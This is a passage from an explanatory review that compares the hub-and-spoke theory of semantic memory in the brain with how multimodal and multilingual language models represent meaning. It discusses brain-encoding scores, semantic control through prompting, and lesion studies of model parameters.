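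LLaVA and SALMONN have parts that look much more like spokes. Each attaches an encoder, a separately trained network that turns a picture or a recording into vectors, which the language model takes as input alongside text. Without its image encoder, LLaVA couldn't process pictures but could still handle text. However, the language model sends nothing back to the encoder, so the word "goat" can't reactivate the encoder's representation of what a goat looks like. The encoder in the original LLaVA, called CLIP, had also learned by matching pictures with captions, so it had already linked some visual information to language before the language model received the picture. LLaVA's similar representations of pictures and captions are therefore only partly a by-product of learning to predict text.

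### Chameleon's separate pictures

Chameleon has no encoder of this sort. It converts each picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed visual vocabulary, and a single network learns from scratch to predict image and text tokens in one sequence. If sharing weights were enough to produce a hub, Chameleon should have a clearer one than LLaVA.

In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) found the opposite. They ran 10,000 photographs and captions through several models and compared the hidden states of image and text tokens. In Chameleon, the typical cosine similarity between the two stayed below 0.10 in every layer. In a newer version of LLaVA, it rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to 0.5 in the late ones. When they clustered the hidden states, every cluster in Chameleon contained only image tokens or only text tokens. Image and text hidden states were also separate in Emu3, which,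 like Chameleon, was trained from scratch on both images and text.

This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues, who found that pictures in Chameleon were closer to their own captions than to other captions. Both results can be true. Suppose that every hidden state has a part of length 4 that marks it as image or text, with the two marks at right angles, and a part of length 1 that carries the meaning. If a picture and its caption have the same meaning part, their cosine is

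$$\frac{1}{4^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.06$$

The picture's cosine with an unrelated caption, whose meaning part is at right angles to the picture's, is 0. The picture passes the relative test even though it is nearly at right angles to its own caption. So Chameleon may have a shared code for meaning that makes up only a small part of each hidden state.

Despite this separation, Serra and colleagues found that text in Chameleon gets information about a picture largely through one token, the marker at the picture's end. They blocked the text from attending either to this marker or to the image tokens themselves, then scored the models on writing captions and answering questions.

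| Model | Task | Intact | Marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | Captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon | Questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | Captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3 | Questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA | Captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA | Questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The marker matters most in Chameleon and hardly at all in LLaVA, where the text tokens draw information directly from the image tokens. Emu3 is a mixed case, since blocking the image tokens hurt its answers to questions more than blocking the marker did. When the marker's hidden state was swapped between pictures of two animals, Chameleon favoured the animal from the other picture in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%.

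This marker in Chameleon is more like a bundle of nerve fibres between two regions than a hub. A lot of information about the picture passes through it, but only as a summary on its way to the text, whereas a hub combines several kinds of information. Serra and colleagues didn't test how information flows in the other direction, when text guides the making of a picture. The design doesn't force information through the marker. After further training with the marker hidden, a model learned to pass the same information through its other image tokens, with little loss.

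It's unclear why the two kinds of model differ. What they produce can explain at most part of the difference. LLaVA produces only text, so its image tokens can become more like words without harming its output, whereas Chameleon has to produce pictures too. But Janus and VILA-U, two other models in the study, also produce pictures and still mix them with text in their late layers. Both started from a trained language model, whereas Chameleon and Emu3 learned from scratch and also use an image vocabulary based on local visual detail. The study can't separate the effects of these two differences.

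Comparing LLaVA with Chameleon complicates the analogy with the brain. LLaVA has the more spoke-like part and mixes images and text better in its shared space. It has these features because engineers attached an image encoder to a model that had already learned language, and children don't learn in that order. Chameleon learns from images and text together, which is closer to how people learn, but it keeps the two largely separate.

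### A loop and a straight line

In the hub-and-spoke theory, signals run from the spokes to the hub and back out through the same spokes. In a transformer, the design behind these language models, signals run only from the first layer to the last. The middle layers are therefore a stage of processing, whereas the ATL is a brain region. Researchers can still damage a stage much as a disease damages a region, because each layer has its own weights. A more important difference is that no group of layers is dedicated to vision or to French.

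The loop lets a hub-and-spoke network settle into a stable state, as the one Rogers and colleagues built did. The brain seems to do something similar. Jackson and colleagues note that in the electrode recordings discussed in *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, signals began to return from the tip of the temporal lobe about 30 milliseconds after the first ones went in. The researchers suggest that these returning signals fill in features of a concept that the input left out. In a transformer, by contrast, layer 20 can't change what layer 10 has already done with the same token.

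A stack of layers can still reproduce a loop. The 2004 network ran for five time steps on each trial, and five stacked layers with identical weights, each receiving the same outside input, would compute the same thing. Real transformers may not settle as that network did, because their weights differ between layers and the number of layers is fixed, but the lack of backward connections doesn't prevent it.

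Another reply is that a language model gets feedback by writing. Each word it produces goes back in at the first layer, so the last layer's output can affect how early layers process everything that follows. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives some evidence that this loop matters. The researchers asked models to shift their own hidden states in a chosen direction. The models did this much better when they could write freely than when the researchers supplied the words, in which case the effect in early layers was close to zero.

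However, feedback through words is slow and carries little information. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 can carry at most $\log_2 50{,}257 \approx 15.6$ bits, whereas the hidden state behind it has 1,600 numbers. A model can make up for this by writing at length, as a person does by working on paper. But it gets no feedback of this kind while reading a prompt, whereas a person's hub and spokes exchange signals within a fraction of a second, before the person has said anything. Writing is therefore more like thinking aloud than like the settling that the theory describes.

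Skip connections are another difference. Since each layer only adds to what it receives, the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{\ell-1} F_k(h_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector of the input token. The original vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The few learned shortcuts in the simulations by Jackson and colleagues carried much less. A transformer's skip connections could instead work like the direct routes between pairs of senses that weakened the hub there, by letting information about a language or a picture travel past the middle layers unchanged. On the other hand, all inputs do pass through the same weights, which is the condition that Jackson and colleagues consider necessary for finding common structure. Chameleon suggests that the condition isn't sufficient in a transformer. Its hidden states have enough room for the same weights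 to handle pictures and text in separate directions.

The recordings give some support for sparse shortcuts in the brain. The researchers used the timing of signals to infer five direct connections from visual areas to the tip of the temporal lobe and 15 in the opposite direction. However, a fast route with several steps can look like a direct one.

### Words without senses

A text-only model has no eyes, ears or hands, so it has no sensory spokes. According to the grounding objection, such a model can't have real concepts, because it defines each word only by its relations to other words, and nothing connects any of those words to the world. Some hub theorists take this view. In *Controlled Semantic Cognition*, Jackson and colleagues write that language models don't understand meanings and just repeat phrases that seem to fit the context, a charge known as "parroting".

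The claim that models only parrot text is hard to square with the intervention experiments. Features that Lindsey and colleagues took from an English prompt also changed the answers in French and Chinese, which we wouldn't expect if the model only stored phrases. The objection that models lack senses is more serious. The network of Rogers and colleagues has two spokes, and a text-only model has only something like the verbal one. It could contain a great deal of information about ostriches, and the similarities among its internal representations could be much like a person's, but it would have no sensory information to connect to the words.

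Hoffman and colleagues offer two partial answers, although they were writing about people. First, they cite work in which researchers accurately inferred words' sensory properties from the words that appear near them, so text contains more about the senses than one might think. That method needs some words with known sensory properties to start from. The second comes from their own model, a hub-and-spoke network that also learned to predict upcoming words. It received sensory features only for concrete words, but abstract words picked up sensory associations from the concrete words that appeared near them. The researchers call this acquired embodiment. "Direction", for example, might become linked to pointing or to steering a car.

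Acquired embodiment can't begin in a text-only model, because no word has a sensory link to pass on. It could begin in a model that also learns from pictures. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) provides a first sign of this in Chameleon. The researchers found the direction that separates image tokens from text tokens and showed that it causally affects how the model handles spatial problems given only in text. The result also held when they found the direction using pictures of random pixels, so the direction seems to reflect a visual way of processing, not knowledge of what particular things look like. The result falls well short of showing that "pear" in Chameleon is connected to the look of a pear.

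The grounding objection is therefore fair against the claim that a text-only model has a hub in the theory's sense, because such a model has only one spoke to connect. The objection is weaker against the narrower claim that a model represents similar meanings in similar ways.

### What semantic control does

A hub would be of little use if it retrieved everything a person knows at once. Hoffman and colleagues give the example that books are heavy, which hardly ever matters to a reader but matters to someone arranging a delivery to a library. Semantic control selects the knowledge a task needs and suppresses strong associations that would otherwise dominate. It depends mainly on the left inferior frontal gyrus and the rear of the left temporal lobe.

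Strokes that damage frontal or temporoparietal areas on the left side of the brain can cause semantic aphasia. People with this condition do badly on tests of meaning but still seem to have the knowledge being tested. They differ from people with semantic dementia in several ways.

| | Semantic dementia | Semantic aphasia |
|---|---|---|
| The same item in different tests | Consistent results | Results vary |
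| Familiar things | Clearly easier | Little or no easier |
| Typical naming error | "Horse" for a zebra | "Acorn" for a squirrel |
| Naming a tiger after the hint "t" | Usually still fails | Often succeeds |
| Naming a tiger after the hint "l" | Often no answer | Often "lion" |

A person who says "tiger" after hearing its first sound must still have known the word. Calling a squirrel "acorn" shows that the person knows something true about squirrels but has produced the wrong piece of knowledge.

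Jackson and colleagues' networks received their task signal from three extra units, one for each artificial sense, which at first connected to every part of the network. In the best design, training gave these units weaker connections to the hub than to the outer layers. The researchers then restricted the connections to one layer at a time. When control acted only on the hub, the network's score for recovering the conceptual structure was about 0.32 lower, on a scale up to 1, than when it acted only on the spokes. Control that acted only on the spokes also scored about 0.11 higher than control that acted on the whole network, despite having fewer connections.

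In the same simulations, depth also helped by shielding the hub from the task. A separate control system can change what the outer layers do while the hub stays stable.

To imitate the two disorders, the researchers added noise to the control units in some runs and removed connections to, from and within the hub in others, matching the total number of errors. The network omitted about as many correct features with either kind of damage. With noisy control, it more often produced features that were irrelevant to the task, like the patient who says "acorn". With a damaged hub, it more often produced the right kind of feature for the wrong thing, like the patient who says "horse". This is good support for separate systems, because nobody had trained the network to make either kind of mistake. But the simulation makes control easier than it is in the brain, because the researchers specify the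 task, while a frontal lobe has to work it out.

The brain recordings fit the prediction that control acts outside the hub. Frontal areas influenced the signals going into the tip of the temporal lobe rather than the tip itself. However, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, the recordings cover only the right hemisphere and one very simple task, whereas semantic control depends mainly on the left hemisphere and matters most in difficult tasks.

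### Control in a language model

The prompt is the closest thing in a language model to the networks' task signal. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes prompting as semantic control over a fixed model, because changing the wording can change which information the model prioritizes while the weights and the item stay the same. Unlike the three control units, though, a prompt has no connections of its own, and the instruction enters as tokens in the same stream as the item it applies to.

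Attention, the mechanism that lets a token draw on earlier ones, would then have to do the selecting. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), a small transformer learned to use attention this way when trained on a task based on tests of human working memory. Its attention came to work like the gates in models of the brain's frontal lobes and striatum, which control what enters memory and what is read out later. The experiment tested only working memory in a small network, so it is not evidence that attention can choose between meanings.

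Attention also uses context to select word meanings, a function the theory doesn't assign to control. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, the context buffer determines which sense of "jam" applies, while a separate top-down signal strengthens weak associations when a task requires them. People with semantic aphasia have particular trouble retrieving these weak associations. In a transformer, attention handles both functions, so understanding "traffic jam" doesn't show that a model has semantic control.

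Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, tested control directly. They used 46 roughly round objects, 25 man-made and 21 fruits and vegetables, with a similar spread of sizes in both groups. People and three language models judged which of two objects was more like a third, either in size or in kind. The researchers turned these choices into maps that place similar objects close together, then rotated and scaled each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible.

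When not told what to compare, the models judged objects by kind. A plain instruction in the prompt changed this more effectively than altering the hidden states directly, and some methods reached human accuracy. Even so, the models' maps matched the human maps poorly, especially for size, despite the generous fitting. The models could evidently select the right property, but they then arranged the objects differently than people do. One possible reason is that kind still slightly influences people when they judge size, or size when they judge kind, which accuracy scores would hardly show.

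If a brain has a stable hub, we would expect it to relate concepts in much the same way in every task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of measuring how people relate 30 tools and reptiles: listing features, choosing the more similar of two items, and rating pairs. The distances between items from one method accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in those from another, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other data from Americans. The structure in GPT-3, a model from 2020, changed more from task to task. We would expect this if the task affected the model's concepts, but GPT-3 may also have been bad at some of the tasks, and the result is weak evidence about current models.

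There is better evidence that models can at least represent a task separately from its content. Studdiford and colleagues describe work by Hendel and others, who took a hidden state from a prompt whose examples implied a rule, such as giving a country's capital, and inserted it into a prompt without those examples. The model then followed the rule. Lindsey and colleagues could also change the task, the concept or the output language without changing the other two. But the rule vectors come from intermediate layers, where the shared space for meaning also is, and in Jackson and colleagues' simulations that is the wrong place for control to act. So models seem to separate task from meaning by using different directions within a hidden state, whereas the brain appears to use different regions.

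The choice of output language looks like a more peripheral kind of control. It selects a form of expression, not an aspect of meaning, much like the signal that makes a network name a pear instead of drawing it. Answering in French doesn't determine whether the weight of a piano matters. In many experiments, a language other than English takes over only in the late layers, away from the shared space. But Qian and Scherrer found that newer models set English as a default in the middle layers, just before the content, so the timing isn't always peripheral.

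Models also differ from the theory in how they suppress concepts. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a model to avoid a concept made the concept easier to recover from its hidden states than not mentioning it at all. This was true even when the prompt described the concept without naming it. Control by inhibition should instead weaken concepts the task doesn't need. The contrast with people is uncertain, though. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, people told not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one. Also, a concept that researchers can recover from a hidden state doesn't necessarily influence the output.

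Damaging the task signal would match the patients more closely. Researchers could add noise to a rule vector, as Jackson and colleagues did to their control units, and examine the mistakes. If the model has something like semantic control, it should start to give true but irrelevant answers, such as a country's currency instead of its capital, and a hint should often correct them.

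## When a model predicts brain activity, are the two organised alike?

Testing which layers of a language model best predict brain activity seems a quicker way to find a hub than checking for its properties one by one. In many studies, the middle layers predict it best. Wu and colleagues found that the hidden states for a text and its translation are also most similar in the middle layers. Together, these findings suggest but do not establish that the middle layers play the hub's part.

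Even if both findings are right, they don't show that the middle layers correspond to the hub. A middle layer could predict brain activity because of something other than the meaning that languages share. The hub is also a single region, the ATL, whereas a brain score can be high anywhere in the brain. If the middle layers corresponded to the hub, they should predict activity in the ATL particularly well, and other layers should do better in at least some of the spokes.

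### Regions that respond to a concept in any format

The study closest to the hub idea is by Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*. They used brain scans of 17 people who had seen 180 concepts, such as "bird" and "emotion", in three formats. The concept's name appeared in a sentence, in a cloud of related words, or next to a picture. For each voxel, the researchers measured how well the responses in the three formats agreed:

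$$C = \frac{1}{3}\left[r(\beta_S, \beta_P) + r(\beta_S, \beta_W) + r(\beta_W, \beta_P)\right]$$

Here $\beta_S$, $\beta_P$ and $\beta_W$ list the voxel's average responses to the 180 concepts shown as sentences, pictures and word clouds, and $r$ is a correlation. A voxel that responds strongly to birds and weakly to art in every format has a high consistency score.

Ryskina and colleagues then fitted encoding models with hidden states from 15 models, some of which also process images. Across 360 areas of the cortex, the models better predicted areas that respond more consistently to concepts. The correlation between consistency and brain score was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds. It was only 0.17 for pictures, partly because the image models also predicted visual areas that respond to pictures but not consistently to concepts.

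The researchers picked out three regions with many consistent voxels. One of them did not respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, but the models still predicted its more consistent voxels better than the less consistent ones. This is good evidence that the match between models and brains isn't limited to regions that specialise in language.

Consistent responses across the three formats are weaker evidence for a code that joins the senses, because every picture came with the concept's name, so participants read the same word in all three. The names ranged in length from "do" to "argumentatively", so a voxel that merely responded more to longer words would count as consistent. The region that did not favour sentences is next to an area that specialises in recognising written words.

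All three regions are in the left hemisphere, one towards the back of the superior temporal lobe, one in the inferior frontal lobe and one towards the back of the lower temporal lobe. None is in the ATL, going by the names of the areas they contain. The hub could still be there, hidden by signal loss or by the researchers' rule of keeping only regions of more than 600 voxels. But the result doesn't favour the ATL over other candidates. It also can't show that middle layers are special, because the researchers reported whichever layer predicted each region best.

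### Kinds of meaning across the cortex

In a second study, *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim direct support for the hub-and-spoke theory. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4 sorted the features into types such as semantic and syntactic, and two people checked a sample. The brain data came from eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories.

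The largest GPT-2 model predicted brain activity best around the middle of its 48 layers. At layer 24, semantic features alone gave a brain score of 0.285, compared with 0.304 for all features. Meaning therefore seems to account for most of the fit, although an equal number of randomly chosen features scored 0.198.

The main test concerned where in the brain each kind of meaning mattered. The researchers crossed five kinds of meaning with five brain regions, which gave 25 pairings, and used earlier brain studies to predict that 10 of these would stand out. Seven did, six of them among the predicted 10. If the seven had been a random draw, the chance of at least six matches would be

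$$\frac{\binom{10}{6}\binom{15}{1} + \binom{10}{7}}{\binom{25}{7}} = \frac{3{,}270}{480{,}700} \approx 0.007$$

The exact count is doubtful, because the description of the result lists eight pairings, all predicted. Either way, the features reproduce a known map of meaning quite well.

Guo, Wu and Yiu interpret this as spokes for concrete and spatial meaning that converge on "abstract hubs" for social meaning in the inferior frontal cortex. But the hub-and-spoke theory places its hub in the ATL and treats the inferior frontal cortex as part of semantic control. The theory's spokes also handle different kinds of input, such as sight and sound, whereas these regions differ in the topics they respond to. All the participants listened to stories while being scanned, so the brain data can't show whether information from different senses converges anywhere.

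The study included an anterior temporal region, where features for emotion and social life stood out. In the graded version of the theory, parts of the ATL favour social concepts, but the centre of the hub should serve concrete concepts just as well, which the study doesn't show.

### Why the middle layers might fit best

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, offer an explanation for the middle layers' success without mentioning a hub. They propose that a model first builds a rich description of the text it has read, then narrows it down to a prediction of the next word. The brain resembles the first phase more than the second.

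Their evidence depends on a quantity called intrinsic dimension. A sheet of paper in a crumpled ball takes up three dimensions of space, but an ant on the sheet can move in only two. The hidden states of a layer may likewise occupy a surface with far fewer dimensions than the numbers that describe them. To estimate how many, the researchers compared the distances from a hidden state to its near neighbours. The number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$ on a surface with $d$ dimensions, so

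$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(r_{2k}/r_k)}$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. If the 20th neighbour is 1.41 times as far away as the 10th, the dimension is about 2. If it is only 1.07 times as far, the dimension is about 10.

Cheng and Antonello used public brain scans of three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better. In one model, OPT-1.3b, the best predictions came from layer 17, which is also where the layers began to get much better at predicting the next word.

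A follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026), extended this to nine models and to recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension was usually the layer that best predicted brain activity, or one next to it. Once the researchers accounted for dimension, how well a layer predicted the next word explained nothing more about its fMRI score. Training a speech model directly to predict brain activity raised both its intrinsic dimension and the amount of information about meaning that the researchers could read from it.

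High dimension alone doesn't make a model good at predicting brain activity. The researchers built random features of the same stories, with dimensions as high as those of the real models. These features never scored above about 0.04, while the real models' best layers scored over 0.1. The researchers conclude that rich features of language cause both the high dimension and the good fit.

This account fits well with the three stages that Wu and colleagues describe, but a rich description of English text does not combine different kinds of input, as a hub would. The language models in these studies learned mostly from English text, so they had few kinds of input to combine, yet their middle layers still predicted brain activity best. Those layers did best across the frontal and temporal language regions, not just in the ATL. The main exception was the area around the primary auditory cortex,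 where the middle layers did no better than the others. We would expect this if that area were a spoke for sound, but also if the brain had several hubs or none.

Cheng and colleagues build on Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth's argument that any system that learns enough from natural language will develop features useful for many purposes, including predicting brain activity. Antonello and Huth were responding to researchers who had taken high brain scores as a sign that the brain, like a language model, learns by predicting the next word. The same objection applies to the hub, because the middle layers may fit the brain well simply by giving the regression the widest choice of useful features.

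### When the layer hardly matters

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same Little Prince recordings of English, Mandarin and French speakers as Zada and colleagues, and predicted activity in 416 brain regions from each layer of multilingual BERT. The map of brain scores looked much the same at every layer, although the hidden states changed steadily from one layer to the next. The layers that best predicted each region didn't run from early ones in sensory regions to late ones in association cortex, and they differed between the three languages.

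English tests on two models that predict the next word gave similar results. In GPT-2, 92% of layer pairs showed no reliable difference in any region. Mistral, a much larger model, had more differences, with the most between layers 1 and 14, where 58 regions differed.

Yang and colleagues also tested FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context, so "jam" has the same vector whether it means traffic or fruit. FastText predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT in all three languages. The average scores for English were 0.0197 for FastText, 0.0157 for BERT's input vectors, which also ignore context, and 0.0141 for BERT's last layer. The last layer's average is slightly lower than the input vectors', although the researchers write in their discussion that the last layer did better. Context still helped in 46 regions, where the last layer explained some activity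 that the input vectors could not.

The highest scores were in the primary auditory cortex, which processes sound. A text model has no information about the narrator's voice, but the encoding model has timing information because it places each word's vector at the moment the narrator says it. Rapid speech therefore changes both the prediction and the auditory cortex's response. The researchers corrected for head movement, slow drift and other factors, but their list of corrections doesn't include speech rate. A high brain score in this region probably has little to do with meaning.

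These results are a problem for the idea that each layer has a counterpart in the brain, but they don't refute the two-phase account. A correlation of 0.014 explains only about 0.02% of the variation in brain activity, so noise could easily hide differences between layers. Each person also provided only about an hour and a half of data, and BERT saw only one sentence at a time. Yang and colleagues point out that *The Little Prince* has simple grammar and a mostly linear plot, which may make context less important than usual. They found no match between intrinsic dimension and brain scores in BERT, so Cheng and colleagues' finding may not hold for every kind of model.

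### What else can produce a good score

How researchers split their data can matter more than which model they test. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) reported that GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, explained all the explainable variation in one set of fMRI recordings from people reading short passages. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the data in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024). Schrimpf and colleagues had shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, so neighbouring sentences from the same passage could end up in different sets. Brain signals drift slowly, so neighbouring sentences tend to have similar recordings whatever their content.

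Feghhi and colleagues measured this effect by building a model with no information about language. It gave sentences in the same passage similar patterns and sentences in different passages unrelated ones. With shuffled data it beat GPT-2 XL, and it accounted for 82% of what GPT-2 XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other.

Shuffling also reversed the ranking of GPT-2's layers. The middle layers predicted brain activity worst when the researchers shuffled sentences and best when they kept passages whole. Cheng and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Guo, Wu and Yiu all tested their encoding models on separate stories or sections, so their studies avoid this error.

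Feghhi and colleagues then kept the passages whole and examined what explained the models' remaining scores. Sentence length and position in the passage explained the entire score of a GPT-2 XL with random weights. For the trained model, those two features and fixed word vectors explained most of the score, and word senses and sentence structure explained a little more. The two experiments had only nine and six participants, who read a few hundred sentences each, so a modest contribution from context would have been hard to detect.

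Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, defends brain scores against some of these worries by comparing 19 language models with six people's responses to 243 sentences. The scores held up when Parra compressed each brain recording to 50 numbers, so they weren't a side effect of having too many voxels. They disappeared for three similar models trained on proteins instead of text.

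The protein-model result shows that learning from language matters, but FastText also learned from language. Parra's scores also fell sharply when the model had no information about word position. This could reflect the loss of sentence structure, but a model without position information may also lose track of sentence length, one of the simple features that mattered in Feghhi and colleagues' analysis.

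Most of Parra's next-word models did best in their final layers, so the studies disagree even about the premise of the tempting inference.

| Study | Models | Layers that predicted the brain best |
|---|---|---|
| Feghhi and colleagues, shuffled sentences | GPT-2 XL | Early and late |
| Feghhi and colleagues, whole passages | GPT-2 XL | Middle |
| Parra | 19 language models | Mostly final |
| Cheng and colleagues | OPT and Pythia | Middle |
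| Guo, Wu and Yiu | GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 | Middle |
| Yang and colleagues | BERT, GPT-2 and Mistral | Little difference |

The evidence is better for the middle layers, since the clearest results against them come from shuffled sentences. But Cheng and colleagues used the same public set of recordings as Guo, Wu and Yiu, so their agreement is not fully independent.

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied a much stricter standard. A model had to beat controls, such as its own features shifted in time, and reproduce the pattern of similarities between one brain recording and another. No language model passed, while repeated recordings in one dataset passed the test of similarity between brains. However, only 35 of the 414 comparisons gave a positive correlation with brain activity, so the results provide little evidence about whether good predictions reflect a shared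 organisation.

### Same words, different organisation

A system that represents only individual words could still get a high brain score. Suppose a voxel's activity rises by 4 for each animal in a sentence, and by another 2 if the larger animal does the chasing. The system can predict the first effect by counting the animals, but it can't predict the second because it doesn't represent who chases whom.

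| Sentence | Word-level system | Voxel |
|---|---|---|
| The dog chased the cat | 2 | 10 |
| The cat chased the dog | 2 | 8 |
| The man chased the dog | 1 | 6 |
| The dog chased the man | 1 | 4 |
| The man chased the boy | 0 | 2 |
| The boy chased the man | 0 | 0 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.96, although the word-level system can't distinguish any sentence from its reversed version. Comparing the distances between sentences wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the two sets of distances correlate at 0.84. The differences in wording between sentences are large enough to dominate both measures. Only comparing each sentence with its reversed version shows the difference, as in Wu and colleagues' control with swapped names.

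Real data also show that equally good predictions don't require the same organisation. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) recorded the magnetic fields of one storyteller's brain and then of 22 listeners' brains. Twenty other people and five language models rated 766 words from the stories on ten aspects of meaning. Overall, the human and model ratings were about equally good at helping to explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the storyteller's, but they were organised differently, especially for animacy, emotion and social content. However, the comparison used the models' written ratings rather than their hidden states.

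A word-level match between a model and brain activity is relevant to the hub-and-spoke theory because the theory is mainly about single concepts. The hub should capture, among other things, that a dog is more like a cat than a piano, but a model can represent this without a hub.

### What a brain score can say about a hub

FastText essentially turns a word into a vector. It has no stack of layers, processes no pictures or sounds, and has no place where different kinds of input are combined. If it can match BERT's brain score, a high score alone can't be evidence that a model has a hub.

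A brain score shows that a model's hidden states contain information related to activity in a particular region, provided that timing and other simple features can't explain the score. This helps to locate candidates for a hub but doesn't show that different senses converge there. To show convergence, researchers would need to fit an encoding model to the ATL's responses to pictures without captions and test it on the same people's responses to spoken words, using scans that recover the signal from the lower ATL. If the middle layers of a model that handles both pictures and speech predicted these responses better than its other layers and fixed word vectors did, the comparison with the hub would be much stronger, and stronger still if this advantage were greater in the ATL than elsewhere.

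Even a result like that would leave open whether the brain or the model uses the information.

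## Does damage to the shared part of a model resemble semantic dementia?

Damaging a system can show whether it uses the information it contains, which a brain score can't. Researchers can also damage a language model far more precisely than a disease damages a brain. If the shared part of a model works like the hub, damaging it should remove knowledge of meaning, whether the input is a picture or text in any language. As in semantic dementia, rare, atypical and specific knowledge should be lost first, and grammar should mostly survive.

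### Removing what three languages share

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, damaged six multilingual models, two each from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. To find out which parameters each language relies on, they trained copies of every model further on novels, such as *Jane Eyre* for English, *Dream of the Red Chamber* for Chinese and *Les Misérables* for French. During training, a parameter's gradient measures how much the model's error would change if that parameter changed slightly. The importance of parameter $\theta_i$ for language $L$ is its size multiplied by the sum of its gradients over all training steps $t$, ignoring their signs:

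$$I_L(\theta_i) = |\theta_i| \sum_t \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_L}{\partial \theta_i^{(t)}}\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_L$ is the model's error on text in that language. The researchers added up each parameter's three scores and called the top 1% the shared core. For the language-specific sets, they ranked the parameters from 0 to 1 within each language and subtracted the higher of the parameter's ranks in the other two languages. A parameter ranked 0.99 for French, 0.60 for English and 0.40 for Chinese would score 0.39 as a French parameter. They then set the top 1% of parameters in one set at a time to zero.

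Because the scores are added across the three languages, the core may include some parameters that matter mainly to one of them. For example, a parameter with scores of 10, 0 and 0 would rank above one with scores of 3, 3 and 3.

The brain data came from the 112 Little Prince listeners. The researchers fitted encoding models to the hidden states of both the intact and damaged models, so rotating the hidden states would have only slightly lowered the correlation with brain activity. Losing the shared core lowered the correlation by 60.32% on average across the whole brain. The drop was largest in temporal and inferior frontal regions, and smaller for French listeners than for the other two groups. As a control, the researchers zeroed parameters at random to separate the effect of losing the core from the effect of losing parameters in general.

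The language-specific lesions did less harm, mostly to predictions for native speakers of the matching language. Lesions for English or French also affected predictions for native speakers of the other language more than predictions for native Chinese speakers.

This looks like the pattern Pobric and colleagues found with magnetic stimulation, where disrupting the ATL affected every category and disrupting a spoke affected only some. But the result is partly built into the method. If researchers pick parameters because three languages rely on them, removing those parameters ought to harm all three. The less predictable findings were that the losses carried over to brain scores and that the language-specific losses matched the listeners' own language.

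### How the damage differs from the disease

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Removing the shared core raised the smaller Qwen2.5 model's perplexity on English Wikipedia text from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A perplexity of 6.75 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 6.75 equally likely tokens. Without the core, its perplexity was about 25 times higher than if it had given the same probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

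No patient with semantic dementia is like this until very late, if ever. Anand, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations*, note that a patient whose doctor asks about their comprehension may reply, "What's comprehension?" The patient no longer knows what the word means but still uses it in a grammatical sentence.

Cui and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict four properties of a sentence from the hidden states: its length, the depth of its grammatical structure, its main phrases, and whether two joined clauses had been swapped. The damage lowered accuracy on all four in all three languages, most for the main phrases and swapped clauses, so grammar suffered badly. None of the four tasks tests what words mean, so it is unclear whether the model lost more meaning than grammar. The closest human condition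 is probably global aphasia, in which words, meaning and grammar all fail.

The study can't locate a hub either. The researchers removed 1% from each component of every layer so that no single layer took most of the damage. They read hidden states only from the last layer, where damage at any depth could show up. In the intact Qwen2.5 model, that layer also kept the three languages well apart, with a separation score of 0.43, where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means completely distinct ones. The lesion reduced the score to 0.06. At least part of the collapse was therefore in the structure that separates languages near the output, not in the space they share.

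Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the brain scores may have fallen simply because the models were so badly damaged. The random control makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since removing random parameters probably does much less harm overall. They propose varying the size of the lesion and comparing lesions that make the model equally bad at predicting text.

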